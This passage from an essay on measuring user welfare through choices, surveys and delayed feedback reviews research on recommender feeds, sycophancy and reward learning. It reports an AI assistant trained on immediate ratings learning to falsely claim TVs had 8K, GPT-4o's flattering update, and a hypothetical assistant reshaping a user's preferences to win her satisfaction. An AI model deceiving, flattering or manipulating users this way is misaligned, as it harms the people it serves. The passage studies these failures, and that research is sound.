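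The long-run self can also make mistakes, including valuing restraint too highly. A person making plans in the afternoon doesn't feel the pleasure she is giving up, and she may be trying to live up to an ideal she doesn't share. The researcher who ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* and left it on the shelf for four months may have kept giving in to more tempting films, or may have overestimated how much a long classic would be worth on an ordinary evening.

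The late-night user could make the same error. If she loves chatting, she gains 6 by staying up and loses only 2.3 the next day. But if she gives the evening's pleasure a quarter of its proper weight when she plans in the afternoon, she expects 1.5 − 2.3 = −0.8 and sets her timer for eleven. A weak-willed user would set the same timer, but only the weak-willed user would be better off stopping at eleven.

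One reply is that people who overvalue restraint should notice once they have tried it. In the phone experiment, the effect of the limits stayed about the same over twelve weeks and persisted six weeks after the final survey. If the limits had mostly deprived people of things they valued, many would probably have loosened them. This is reasonable evidence that the average participant did not overvalue restraint, though some people may have stuck to a limit that did them no good. About 42% of participants said at the start that they did not want to change their phone use, so a developer who imposed limits on everyone would overrule them.

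Another reply is to make the plan easier to revise. Allcott and colleagues point out that a limit people can't change may lock them into something they regret, while one they can remove instantly may not restrain them. They randomly assigned participants limits that they could extend immediately, after a wait of two, five or twenty minutes, or not at all. If a temptation fades quickly, even a short wait gives the person a chance to decide without it.

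An assistant could also ask the user at eleven o'clock to wait two minutes before continuing. She might go to bed if she only wanted one more joke, but she can wait and carry on if she is lonely or has just remembered that her train leaves at six. The delay works better than a fixed bedtime because it lets her act on things she did not know in the afternoon. But a strong craving can also outlast two minutes, so her waiting does not show that staying up was good for her.

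## What people say they want and what they choose

A developer could ask the late-night user what she wants instead of inferring it from her behavior. Her answer would be evidence of a stated preference, which an observer infers from what someone says she wants, values or would choose. But the developer could ask in several ways, and each question would be about something slightly different.

| Kind of self-report | Possible question for the late-night user |
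|---|---|
| Item survey | Do you want more replies like this one? |
| Hypothetical choice | Would you choose to keep chatting or to go to bed at eleven? |
| Predicted happiness | Which of the two would make you feel happier? |
| Life satisfaction | Which would make you more satisfied with your life, all things considered? |
| Statement of values | What matters to you in how you spend your evenings? |

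Her answers can support different choices without contradicting one another. She may like the latest reply, expect to be happier if she sleeps, and still say she would stay up because her sister needs the travel plan by morning.

### A better-paid job with less sleep

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, tested whether people would choose what they expect to make them happiest. They surveyed 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a nationally representative sample of 1,000 American adults, and 633 students at Cornell University. Participants read between one and ten scenarios with two options each, and most said both which option they would choose and which they thought would make them happier.

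One scenario offered two jobs that were otherwise almost identical. The first paid $80,000 a year and left time for about 7.5 hours of sleep. The second paid $140,000, but its unusual schedule left time for only about 6.

Across the scenarios, people's choices matched their predictions of happiness 83% of the time on average. When the two differed, they usually differed in the same direction. The table gives examples, excluding students who expected no difference in happiness.

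| First option or second option | Happier with first, would choose second | Happier with second, would choose first |
|---|---|---|
| More sleep or more income (Denver patients) | 12% | 1% |
| More sleep or more income (national sample) | 7% | 1% |
| More sleep or more income (students) | 23% | 1% |
| Following an interest or a practical career (students) | 35% | 3% |
| A more social college or a more selective one (students) | 22% | 3% |
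| An apple or an orange (students) | 3% | 2% |

In all seven scenarios that set money against something else, people favored the money more often when choosing than when predicting which option would make them happier. The choice of fruit was a check on the method, since it affects hardly anything except enjoyment, and people's choices there nearly always matched their predictions.

The students also had to choose between socializing and getting enough sleep for their schoolwork. Seventeen percent expected to be happier with the sleep but would socialize anyway, while 6% expected to be happier socializing but would sleep. If the late-night user predicted that she would be happier in bed and kept typing, she would be making the same kind of choice as the 17%.

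Some of the disagreement probably came from the survey design, because people who see two similar questions may assume they should answer them differently. The share favoring an option differed between choice and predicted happiness by an average of 10.8 percentage points when the same people answered both questions, and by 7.4 points when separate groups answered them.

The wording of the survey question also mattered. Among the Denver patients, choices conflicted with predicted life satisfaction 11% of the time, compared with 17% for each of two questions about happiness. A developer who wants survey answers that match what people would choose should therefore probably ask about satisfaction. But the choices in this study were hypothetical, so even the 83% figure only measures agreement between two kinds of statement.

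### Purpose, family, control and status

To find out what else the students cared about when choosing, Benjamin and colleagues had them compare the options on eleven other aspects of life, such as health, romance and physical comfort. The researchers then estimated how strongly each aspect predicted the students' choices when the others stayed the same.

Happiness influenced the students' choices most. For each point in an option's favor on a seven-point happiness scale, students moved 0.46 points toward choosing it on a six-point scale. The corresponding figures were 0.12 for a sense of purpose, 0.08 each for control over one's life and family happiness, and 0.06 for social status. Happiness alone explained 38% of the variation in choices, and all twelve aspects together explained 41%. The researchers surveyed 230 of the students twice to estimate the random error in their answers. Purpose,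 control, family happiness and status still had an influence after correcting for that error.

The other aspects mattered more in the decision between following an interest and taking up a practical career. Happiness explained only 24% of the variation there, and all twelve aspects explained 37%. The estimated weights were 0.27 for the student's own happiness, 0.21 for family happiness, 0.17 for purpose and 0.16 for status. If the practical career looks two points worse for a student's own happiness but one point better on each of the other three, the loss (2 × 0.27 = 0.54) equals the gain (0.21 + 0.17 + 0.16 = 0.54).

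A student who takes that career may know exactly what she is giving up. An AI career adviser that steered her toward whatever she expected to make her happiest would overrule her, as if her purpose, her status and her parents' happiness didn't count. When the researchers asked the students directly, only 7% said that any choices they had made against their predicted happiness were mistakes. 23% thought they would regret such a choice, but someone can regret what she gave up and still think her decision was right.

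Weakness of will does not explain the pattern either. Some participants reported both what they thought they would choose and what they would want themselves to choose, and the two answers differed in 28% of cases. Purpose, family and the other aspects still mattered when the researchers analyzed what participants would want themselves to choose instead of what they thought they would choose.

Some of the choices may still have been mistakes. The psychologist Christopher Hsee and colleagues found similar conflicts and concluded that people give too much weight to things they can count, such as a salary, and too little to how an option will feel. People's tendency to choose the $140,000 job could reflect a goal such as supporting their parents, or it could arise because an extra $60,000 is easier to picture than an extra ninety minutes of sleep every night.

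In *Do People Seek to Maximize Happiness?* (2010), an earlier version of the paper, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues also consider whether social or moral pressure distorted the answers. They doubt that it explains why people chose more money, since such pressure would probably push them toward the lower income.

### Ranking tweets by what users ask for

On social media, the difference between behavior and stated preferences affects what millions of people read. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied Twitter, now called X, whose algorithm favored tweets that a user was likely to engage with, for example by replying or lingering for two minutes. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected, for each one, the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most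 recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then answered questions about all these tweets in random order.

The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than the most recent tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations. They were also more partisan and more hostile toward opposing political groups, by 0.24 standard deviations each. Readers felt worse about their political opponents after reading them, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own side, by 0.08.

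Users said they wanted to see tweets like the algorithm's picks only slightly more than tweets like the most recent ones, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the recent ones by 0.18 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it. A system that learned preferences from time spent would have inferred that the algorithm was giving users what they wanted.

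The recent tweets came from accounts that users had chosen to follow, so the comparison already allows for the fact that some people follow angry accounts. Users might still have wanted the angriest tweets from those accounts and had no way to request them, which is why their answers about individual tweets are useful.

Milli and colleagues then used these answers to build a third feed. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's.

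This feed was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It showed less hostility toward the reader's own side and about the same amount toward the other side. Compared with the algorithm's selection, it did not significantly change how readers felt about either side. Some users may want to hear less from people who disagree with them, and a desire theorist could count that as a benefit, though an objective list theorist who values knowledge might count it as a loss.

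A small change to the ranking avoided much of the problem. With only three possible scores for about twenty tweets, many tweets must tie. When the researchers broke ties in favor of tweets without hostility, the feed contained much less hostility and did not show users more tweets from their own side. However, the users had not asked for this rule, which the researchers added to serve a social goal of their own.

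The third feed was an exploratory simulation that drew on a very small pool of tweets, about half of which the algorithm had selected for engagement. A platform could choose from thousands and might find civil tweets from the other side that users would welcome. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and nobody used the new feed for long enough to show whether they would stay with it.

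### Designing a feed for someone else

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026), a later study of 20 Americans aged 19 to 24, suggests that people may ask for more balance when choosing for others. Participants first had one minute to scroll through eight Facebook posts and react instinctively. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable news sources than to unreliable ones, but had not engaged with reliable sources any more while scrolling.

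The study cannot show how common this gap is, because Kim and colleagues excluded the four people who did not have it. The two tasks also differed in more than whether people were asked or observed. One encouraged quick reactions under a timer, and the other made people divide a limited budget. Some of the gap might have disappeared if participants had had ten minutes to think before clicking.

In an interview, each participant then arranged posts into an ideal feed for one of three invented characters: a liberal activist, an undecided voter or a young conservative. The feeds mostly had trustworthy sources at the top. They were also about as politically mixed as a feed that ranked the same posts by engagement, so they showed little sign of the narrowing that Milli and colleagues had found. But the researchers had deliberately chosen posts from across the political spectrum, and choosing balanced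 news for an invented person is easier than reading it yourself.

Two participants wanted educational and trustworthy feeds but did not know which sources were reliable, and they ended up favoring attention-grabbing posts. A system that learned only from their rankings would not have learned that they were trying to provide accurate information.

### Reasons behind a preference

A ranking or comparison records which option someone favors but not why. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), Yao, Hwang and colleagues looked for the reasons in comments people wrote about their conversations with language models. They selected conversations about values or controversial subjects and used a language model to sort the comments by reason, allowing several reasons for each comment.

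Only 11.4% of the comments attributed the person's preference between replies to value alignment, meaning agreement with the values a reply expressed. Helpfulness was mentioned in 55.7% and factual accuracy in 29.5%. Even in the quarter of cases where the two replies differed most in values, only 10.4% mentioned value alignment. A developer who treated every preference as support for one set of values would therefore often be measuring something else, such as helpfulness or accuracy.

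The true influence of values could be larger than 11.4%, because that figure counts only the reasons people gave. Someone who dislikes the moral outlook of a reply may call it unhelpful, and people do not always know why they prefer something.

Asking people about their general values does not solve the problem. Yao and colleagues gave a standard values questionnaire to more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, then asked them to rank the values that mattered in particular situations. The questionnaire predicted which of two values a person would rank higher only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People ranked conformity above making their own decisions when the subject was law and social justice, but below it when the subject was their own life choices. If the late-night user says that she values her health, an assistant still knows little about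 what she would want at midnight.

The participants' rankings for a particular situation were more informative. An AI judge rated 95.3% of their written answers as consistent with the values they had ranked, but this figure could make the rankings seem more informative than they were. When the researchers swapped the top two values, the judge still rated 84.5% of the answers as consistent, so many answers gave little indication of which value came first.

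### Reflecting before the reward is learned

Another method helps people work out their reasons before a system learns a reward from them. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a personal reward model from a conversation with four steps:

1. The person sees several different examples of how an AI agent behaves and explains what she thinks of each.
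2. A language model suggests which features she seems to be judging by, along with others she has not mentioned. She says whether they matter and can revise her earlier answers.
3. The system finds the example it is least sure about and asks her to explain her view of it.
4. A language model reads the whole conversation and uses it to judge new behavior on her behalf.

For the third step, the system measures its uncertainty as

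uncertainty = 1 − |P(acceptable) − P(unacceptable)|

If the system gives the two verdicts probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, its uncertainty is 0.9. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, its uncertainty is 0.1, so it has little reason to ask.

In one study, 21 people taught the system what they meant by "respectful" behavior. They judged an agent that collected apples on a small grid where other agents had their own orchards. One participant considered only whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while three others each considered seven features of its behavior. One feature that came up in the group was whether the agent collected garbage before apples. The personal reward models agreed with their users' later judgments 68% of the time, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. A similar system that collected explanations but skipped the reflective dialogue scored 59%. In a second study,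 nine people judged what a driverless car should do in an unavoidable accident. The personal reward models scored 65%, and the system without the dialogue scored 53%.

These gains are useful but modest, and the samples were small. Ordinary training can do better with enough examples. In the driverless-car study, a small neural network trained on 30 judgments from each person reached 79%, but the same approach reached only 59% in the apple study. The conversations used GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models, so a newer one might learn more from them.

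It is also unclear how much the participants discovered about their own views and how much they took from the system. Only 8 of the 30 went back to revise their answers after the second step, but several said the suggested features had changed their idea of respect. Because participants judged the test cases after the conversation, the system would have been better at predicting someone's judgments if it had persuaded her to care about garbage.

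People who form their preferences as they go will always be somewhat open to this influence. A developer could measure it by varying the suggestions at random and checking whether the final reward models varied with them. If they did, the late-night user's reward could depend on whether the system happened to mention sleep or companionship.

### Flattering answers

When people have time to reflect on an answer, they also have time to think about how it will look. Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. The late-night user might tell her assistant that she wants early nights and serious books because she would like to be the sort of person who wants them. Bernheim points out that even people who answer honestly can show this bias if they believe their own flattering story.

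He and the economist Jim Andreoni saw signs of the bias in pilot surveys. Very few people rated their current happiness below 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, but such ratings were common when people described their past. They also asked one group to predict how happy they would feel after an unpleasant event. A second group predicted how happy they would say they were if someone asked them after that event, and they gave significantly higher numbers. People apparently expect to hide some of their unhappiness. These findings are preliminary, but they suggest that a system that asks its users how they are could miss some who are doing badly.

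Researchers try to reduce the bias in several ways. Kim and colleagues avoided labels such as "divisive" and had participants design feeds for invented characters, although people may then describe what they think is good for others. Yao and colleagues asked participants separately what their community expected and what they personally thought was right, and got similar but not identical answers. A developer could likewise ask the late-night user what a good assistant should do for people in general before asking what she wants from hers.

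The assistant could also act on her answer, for example by offering to stop at eleven the next evening if she says she wants early nights. Someone who only wanted to sound disciplined would then have a reason to reconsider that answer.

People can sincerely hold an ideal that they fail to live up to. The people in the phone experiment who paid for limits on their own use were doing more than describing themselves favorably. A developer would be wrong to dismiss every stated preference that conflicts with a user's clicks, because someone who sincerely wants to change would also show that conflict.

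### Bernheim's case for choice

Because of problems like these, Bernheim bases welfare on choices and gives self-reports only a supporting role. He accepts that choices are constructed judgments too, but Norma makes them for the same purpose as an adviser choosing on her behalf. When she answers a survey, she is trying to answer a question, and she may weigh the considerations differently.

Suppose Norma is at a party and says wine would make her happier than soda, but she chooses soda because she has to drive home. The word "happier" left out something that matters to her. A broader word, such as "satisfying", may cover everything that matters to her but still lead her to give some of it too much weight. If her parents used to say "you must feel satisfied" whenever she finished a hard task, she may associate the word with self-discipline. She could then report that soda would be more satisfying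 on an evening when she has good reason to choose wine.

Asking people how they feel in the moment also leaves open how much each moment should count. If a phone asks the late-night user every hour how she feels, her answers don't show how much a pleasant evening should count against a tired morning. Kahneman and colleagues would give every moment equal weight. Bernheim would leave the weighting to her, and she does it when she chooses how to spend the evening.

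Bernheim argues that if people are asked to imagine what they would choose, their self-reports matter only because they predict choices. If the question is meant to measure something else, a defender of self-reports has to say what that is and why it is a better standard of welfare than an informed choice.

This argument is strong for considered choices, such as which of two jobs to take, but much weaker for clicks. Someone who stops to read a furious tweet is hardly choosing what is best for her overall. When a survey asks whether she wants more tweets like it, she is closer to the position of an adviser deciding what the feed should contain. Her answer can therefore deserve more weight than her click, even by Bernheim's own test of purpose. Bernheim could reply that her answer is really a hypothetical choice about her future feed. That seems right, but then a developer cannot favor behavior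 over words just because behavior is observed.

Bernheim assumes that people choose in order to benefit themselves, but the students studied by Benjamin and colleagues also gave weight to their families' happiness. A student who takes a practical career for her parents' sake may be choosing what she thinks is right even though it makes her own life somewhat worse. Her choice shows what she wants to happen overall, but not how much of that is good for her. Asking her whom she was choosing for might reveal more than watching further choices.

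Bernheim finds self-reports useful for predicting choices people have not made, or would have made differently with better information. For example, people who underestimate how unpleasant a long commute is may choose the wrong home. Reports from people who already commute could help an analyst estimate what people choosing a home would do if they knew. The analyst does not have to decide whether happiness or life satisfaction is the correct measure, because both can go into the prediction. Bernheim cites experiments in which combining several measures gave much more accurate predictions than taking one at face value.

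A developer could use the late-night user's reports of tiredness, enjoyment and satisfaction in the same way, to predict when she would stop if she knew how she would feel the next day. But even with that knowledge, she might choose one stopping time in the afternoon and another at midnight. Better self-reports could then help the developer predict both choices more accurately without giving a reason to follow one over the other.

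## Feedback given at once and feedback given after the outcome

A developer who asks users what they think also has to decide when to ask. The late-night user rated her assistant highly at midnight and wished she had gone to bed earlier only after several tired days. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that it had trained partly on this kind of immediate approval, and withdrew it within days.

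### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that the company began releasing on Thursday 24 April. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

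OpenAI trains such models by scoring their replies with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favor agreeable replies, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

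A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the primary signal gives a candid reply 7 points and a flattering one 5, while the thumbs data give them 4 and 9. The candid reply scores higher, 6.7 to 5.4, if the thumbs data count for 10% of the total, but the flattering reply scores higher, 6.6 to 5.8, if they count for 40%. Nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs data contributed to the actual update. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself.

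The tests before release did not catch the problem, and none of them measured sycophancy specifically. In a trial with a small number of users, OpenAI got good results on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because users seemed to like the model. The trial was unlikely to correct the training signal, because both relied on how people reacted at the time. If users reward flattery, it will score as an improvement in any test based on their reactions.

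In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. It did not measure what happened to people who acted on the sycophantic advice. The episode is therefore good evidence that immediate approval can mislead a developer, but weak evidence about how much harm results.

### Judging the purchase as well as the conversation

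Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested a remedy that they call hindsight simulation. People often rate advice by predicting where it will lead, and the advice itself can distort that prediction. Liang and colleagues therefore distinguish two ways of estimating how well things will go for a person after a conversation:

- Foresight value is the expected utility given what the person believes after the conversation.
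- Hindsight value is the expected utility given what a separate model of the world predicts.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on sale has it. Buying a suitable television would be worth 1 to her, buying an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. If the assistant tells her the truth, she buys nothing. If it falsely claims that television A has 8K, she buys it. If she is 90% sure that the claim is true, her foresight value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, so she rates the false answer higher than the true one. A world model that includes the television's real features gives a hindsight value of −1, which reverses the ranking.

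The method works only if the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant said. If the world model's prompt included the conversation, the model might treat the false claim as true and predict a happy customer. Liang and colleagues leave the conversation out. The world model can still be wrong. If it assigned a 30% chance to television A having 8K, the hindsight value would be 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, but the assistant could not raise that figure by being more persuasive, because its words affect only what the customer decides to buy.

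To produce one training example, the researchers took these steps:

1. A simulated customer with a particular requirement talks to the assistant and buys one of three products or none.
2. The world model simulates what the customer then finds out, such as whether the television has 8K.
3. A simulated judge sees two such episodes, including their outcomes, and picks the one with the better service.

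For comparison, the researchers also trained assistants on immediate feedback, which leaves out the second step. The assistants were two fairly small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and a larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, served as both judge and world model. Each product belonged to one of ten categories and had a price and eight other features that the assistant could see and the customer could not. For each task, the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,200 other cases for testing.

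They scored each customer's result 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that fails the requirement. A customer who bought a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Suppose two 8K televisions cost $1,500 and $1,850, and one without 8K costs $1,000. A customer who needs 8K scores 1 for buying the $1,500 television, 1,500/1,850 = 0.81 for the $1,850 one, and −1 for the $1,000 one.

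The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B. Satisfaction is also on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers trained some assistants by reinforcement learning and others by direct preference optimization.

| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reinforcement learning | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Direct preference optimization | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
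| Direct preference optimization | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

As training on immediate feedback continued, satisfaction rose and utility fell. The assistant learned to hide bad features and exaggerate good ones, for example by falsely claiming that televisions had 8K. An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something unsuitable, since no other result scores below zero. Simulated restaurant recommendations and course advice showed the same pattern.

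Hindsight feedback largely removed the incentive to deceive, but a utility of 0.18 is only modestly better than the 0 an assistant would score by talking everyone out of buying. The world model did not have to be very good, since utility after reinforcement learning was still 0.12 when Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes itself.

### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people recruited online. Each participant received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and asked the assistant about products. The assistant gave answers prepared in advance. Participants decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used this choice to measure regret.

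| | Assistant trained on immediate feedback | Assistant trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first row would have considered the two assistants equally good. People's first ratings were significantly correlated with their utility for the assistant trained on hindsight feedback, but not for the other assistant. An immediate rating that is informative about welfare when an assistant is honest may therefore become uninformative after a developer trains the assistant to raise that rating.

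### What the shopping task decides in advance

This is strong evidence that immediate approval can reward deception, and that information about outcomes can reduce the problem. It is weaker evidence that hindsight reveals welfare, because the researchers gave each shopper a goal. The second rating could correct a false belief about whether the television had 8K, but the researchers assumed that having 8K was good for the shopper. The late-night user has no assigned goal. To simulate her hindsight, a developer would have to predict her tiredness, her mood and perhaps her friendships, then decide how much each matters.

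Language models also stood in for people throughout the training. The human study tested the finished assistants on real people, but the purchases were imaginary and participants gave the second rating in the same session, so nobody could get used to a new television or discover that its picture looked no sharper from the sofa. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long, multi-stage processes.

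Hindsight can also be one-sided. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information. Suppose an assistant mistakenly tells a shopper that no television has 8K when one does. She buys nothing and scores 0 instead of 1, but she learns nothing that would lead her to lower her rating. An assistant that ended every conversation at eleven might also avoid criticism, because a user who goes to bed never learns what the next hour would have been like.

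Ratings given after real outcomes also depend on luck. Suppose an assistant recommends a train connection that works nine times out of ten. Travelers who make it rate the advice 5 and those who miss it rate it 1, for an average of 4.6. A slower route that never fails gets a 4. The average correctly favors the connection if those ratings reflect what the journeys are worth, but a single traveler who missed it would favor the slower route. A developer can average over many users or simulated outcomes, though this is harder when the advice concerns one person's divorce or career.

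People who know how something turned out tend to believe that it was predictable, which psychologists call hindsight bias. For example, a traveler may blame an AI assistant for failing to foresee a delay that nobody could have foreseen. Later ratings also rely on memory, so they can fail to reflect how long an experience lasted.

### Asking again after days or weeks

How long a developer should wait depends on how slowly the consequences appear. Liang and colleagues prove that if a judge sees the first N periods after a conversation, the estimated difference in utility between two options can be wrong by at most

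γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward)/(1 − γ)

Here γ is the weight of each period relative to the one before. If each day counts for 90% as much as the previous one and a day's reward can vary by 1 point, the largest possible error is 9 points with no hindsight (N = 0), about 4.3 with a week of hindsight and about 0.4 with a month. The result assumes that the person's preferences don't change.

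In the two-week browser trial by Gebreegziabher and colleagues, the follow-up came an average of about 44 hours after the first rating, and trust fell in 32 of the 40 cases where it changed. The p-value was 0.045, meaning that a shift at least this large would occur by chance about 4.5% of the time if trust had not really changed. Trust was the only one of five qualities with a p-value below the usual 5% threshold. If none of the five had really changed, five independent tests would still have a 23% chance of producing at least one p-value that low.

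The interviews give better reasons to take the revisions seriously. One participant confidently emailed colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, and a colleague replied that the policy no longer existed. The participant's later judgment was better because it used a fact that the earlier one lacked. Another participant became more critical of the model's affirming tone because the repeated surveys drew her attention to it. Her later judgment may also have been better, but she changed it partly because she was surveyed. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate better judgment from changed expectations or hindsight bias.

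Some users report regret unprompted. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with a language model, describes about 50 cases in which people sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that the AI had written or coached. Many regretted it at once, and some said the message "wasn't me". The consequences included rejection and damaged relationships. But the cases cannot show how often such advice goes wrong, since someone whose message led to a reconciliation may have had no reason to return and say so.

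### Proposals to train for the long term

In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) use the term for training on immediate preferences with too little attention to later consequences. They argue that the same help can be valuable today and harmful when repeated. An assistant that does a student's work saves effort now but may prevent the student from learning. A companion that never disagrees may be comforting now but make ordinary friendships seem tiring. In a year-long study they cite, AI made cancer specialists more productive at first, but the specialists gradually lost expertise. Ratings of each reply would probably reflect the early gain in productivity but not the gradual loss of expertise.

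They also warn that a longer horizon is not enough if a company measures the wrong thing. Developers of recommender systems moved from counting clicks to pursuing long-term value, but mostly measured that value by whether users stayed. If OpenAI measured "long-term user satisfaction" this way, a late-night user who came back every evening would count as a success, no matter how tired she was.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that companies offer at least one optional mode trained for users' long-term well-being. Users could choose a role for the assistant, such as a coach who challenges them, and overrule its advice. With their permission, the company would ask them days or weeks later about things like regret and progress toward their goals.

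One difficulty is working out which replies were responsible for the answers. If the late-night user gives her evening 2 out of 5 a week later, that single number has to be divided among dozens of replies. Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of training signal, which differ in cost:

- The cheapest scores each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as offering support without endorsing everything the person says.
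- A more expensive signal comes from a model that predicts, partway through a conversation, how it will eventually turn out.
- The most expensive compares whole conversations by their actual results, such as which one left less regret.

A predictive model could divide the late-night user's rating among the replies. Suppose that at ten o'clock it predicts a final rating of 4, at eleven it predicts 4.5, and at midnight it predicts 3. She eventually gives a 2. The replies between ten and eleven get a credit of 0.5, those between eleven and midnight a penalty of 1.5, and those after midnight a penalty of 1. But this method only distributes the rating she gave, so if that rating is a poor measure of her welfare, each reply receives a share of the error.

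Denton and colleagues raise a related problem. During a month of using an assistant, someone may also change jobs, fall ill or make a friend, so it is hard to tell what effect the assistant had. Randomly assigning users to different versions, as in the trials of relationship-seeking models, would help, but these trials are slow and expensive.

Both papers argue for a research program, but neither tests a system trained the way it recommends. Gebreegziabher and colleagues collected real ratings over time but did not train a model on them. Liang and colleagues trained models on hindsight feedback, but with simulated judges and outcomes that appeared immediately. Experiments therefore support the claim that immediate feedback causes harm, at least in simple tasks, but the benefits of training on people's judgments weeks later are still largely a prediction.

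### When the assistant changes the judge

Waiting longer for feedback can introduce a problem that better information does not solve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical woman, Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's developers have trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging healthy meals. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

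In Carroll and colleagues' model, a person's reward function depends on her cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. An AI system's actions can change that state as well as the world around her. The developer then has to decide which of the person's reward functions to use to evaluate what happened.

Suppose an assistant can either draw the late-night user into a week of late chats or leave her evenings alone. At the start, she values such a week at −4. After one week of late chats, her tastes have changed and she values any such week at 6. A quiet week is worth 0 to her both before and after the change. The table compares the totals over four weeks.

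| Who judges | Four weeks of late chats | Four quiet weeks |
|---|---|---|
| The person she was at the start | 4 × (−4) = −16 | 0 |
| The person she is during each week | −4 + 6 + 6 + 6 = 14 | 0 |
| The person she is at the end | 4 × 6 = 24 | 0 |

If a developer asked her only at the end, she would say that every late week had been good, including the first. She might remember accurately how tired she had been and what she had missed, but mind less than she used to. Hindsight simulation would not detect this change because it treats her preferences as fixed. It stops an assistant from gaining by distorting a person's predictions, but the assistant could still gain by changing her preferences.

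Carroll and colleagues argue that judging by the final state gives a system the most freedom to influence people, because it ignores every earlier objection. They think ordinary training on human comparisons resembles this, since annotators judge a reply after reading it. A model can then win comparisons by flattering annotators or sounding authoritative.

The length of time over which a system maximizes reward also matters. If the assistant in the example considered only one week and used her reactions during that week, it would leave her alone, because the first week of chats is worth −4. Over two weeks, the chats are worth −4 + 6 = 2, so it would draw her in. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple cases with two possible reward functions and an irreversible change. In these cases, a system that maximizes the person's reactions at the time will bring about the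 change if it plans far enough ahead and her average reward can be higher after the change than without it.

But a longer horizon can also expose harm. Clickbait gets clicks but later makes users trust the recommendations less, and a system has an incentive to avoid it only if it takes later effects into account. Extending the horizon, as Denton and colleagues recommend, could therefore stop an assistant from causing regret, or give it an incentive to change users so that they no longer feel regret.

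Letting the earlier self decide doesn't always help. If the user already loved late chats when the developer recorded her preferences, the assistant would keep her up even after she began to want something else. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They also adapt Derek Parfit's example of a man who wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served only his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

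A more cautious rule allows a policy only if every self the person could become would judge it at least as good as the assistant doing nothing. The late chats fail this test because the starting self gives them −16, and many useful policies would fail it too. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or can be too cautious to be practical. Their examples are deliberately simple and assume that the developer knows all the reward functions, which would be much harder to learn for real people.

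The same numbers could apply to an assistant that persuades a shy user to join a choir. She dreads the first week, which is worth −4 to her, but then comes to love singing and values each later week at 6. Most people would approve of this influence and disapprove of the late chats, even though the table is the same. Carroll and colleagues likewise note that a different story can make the influence in their own examples seem desirable.

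### Endorsement with limits

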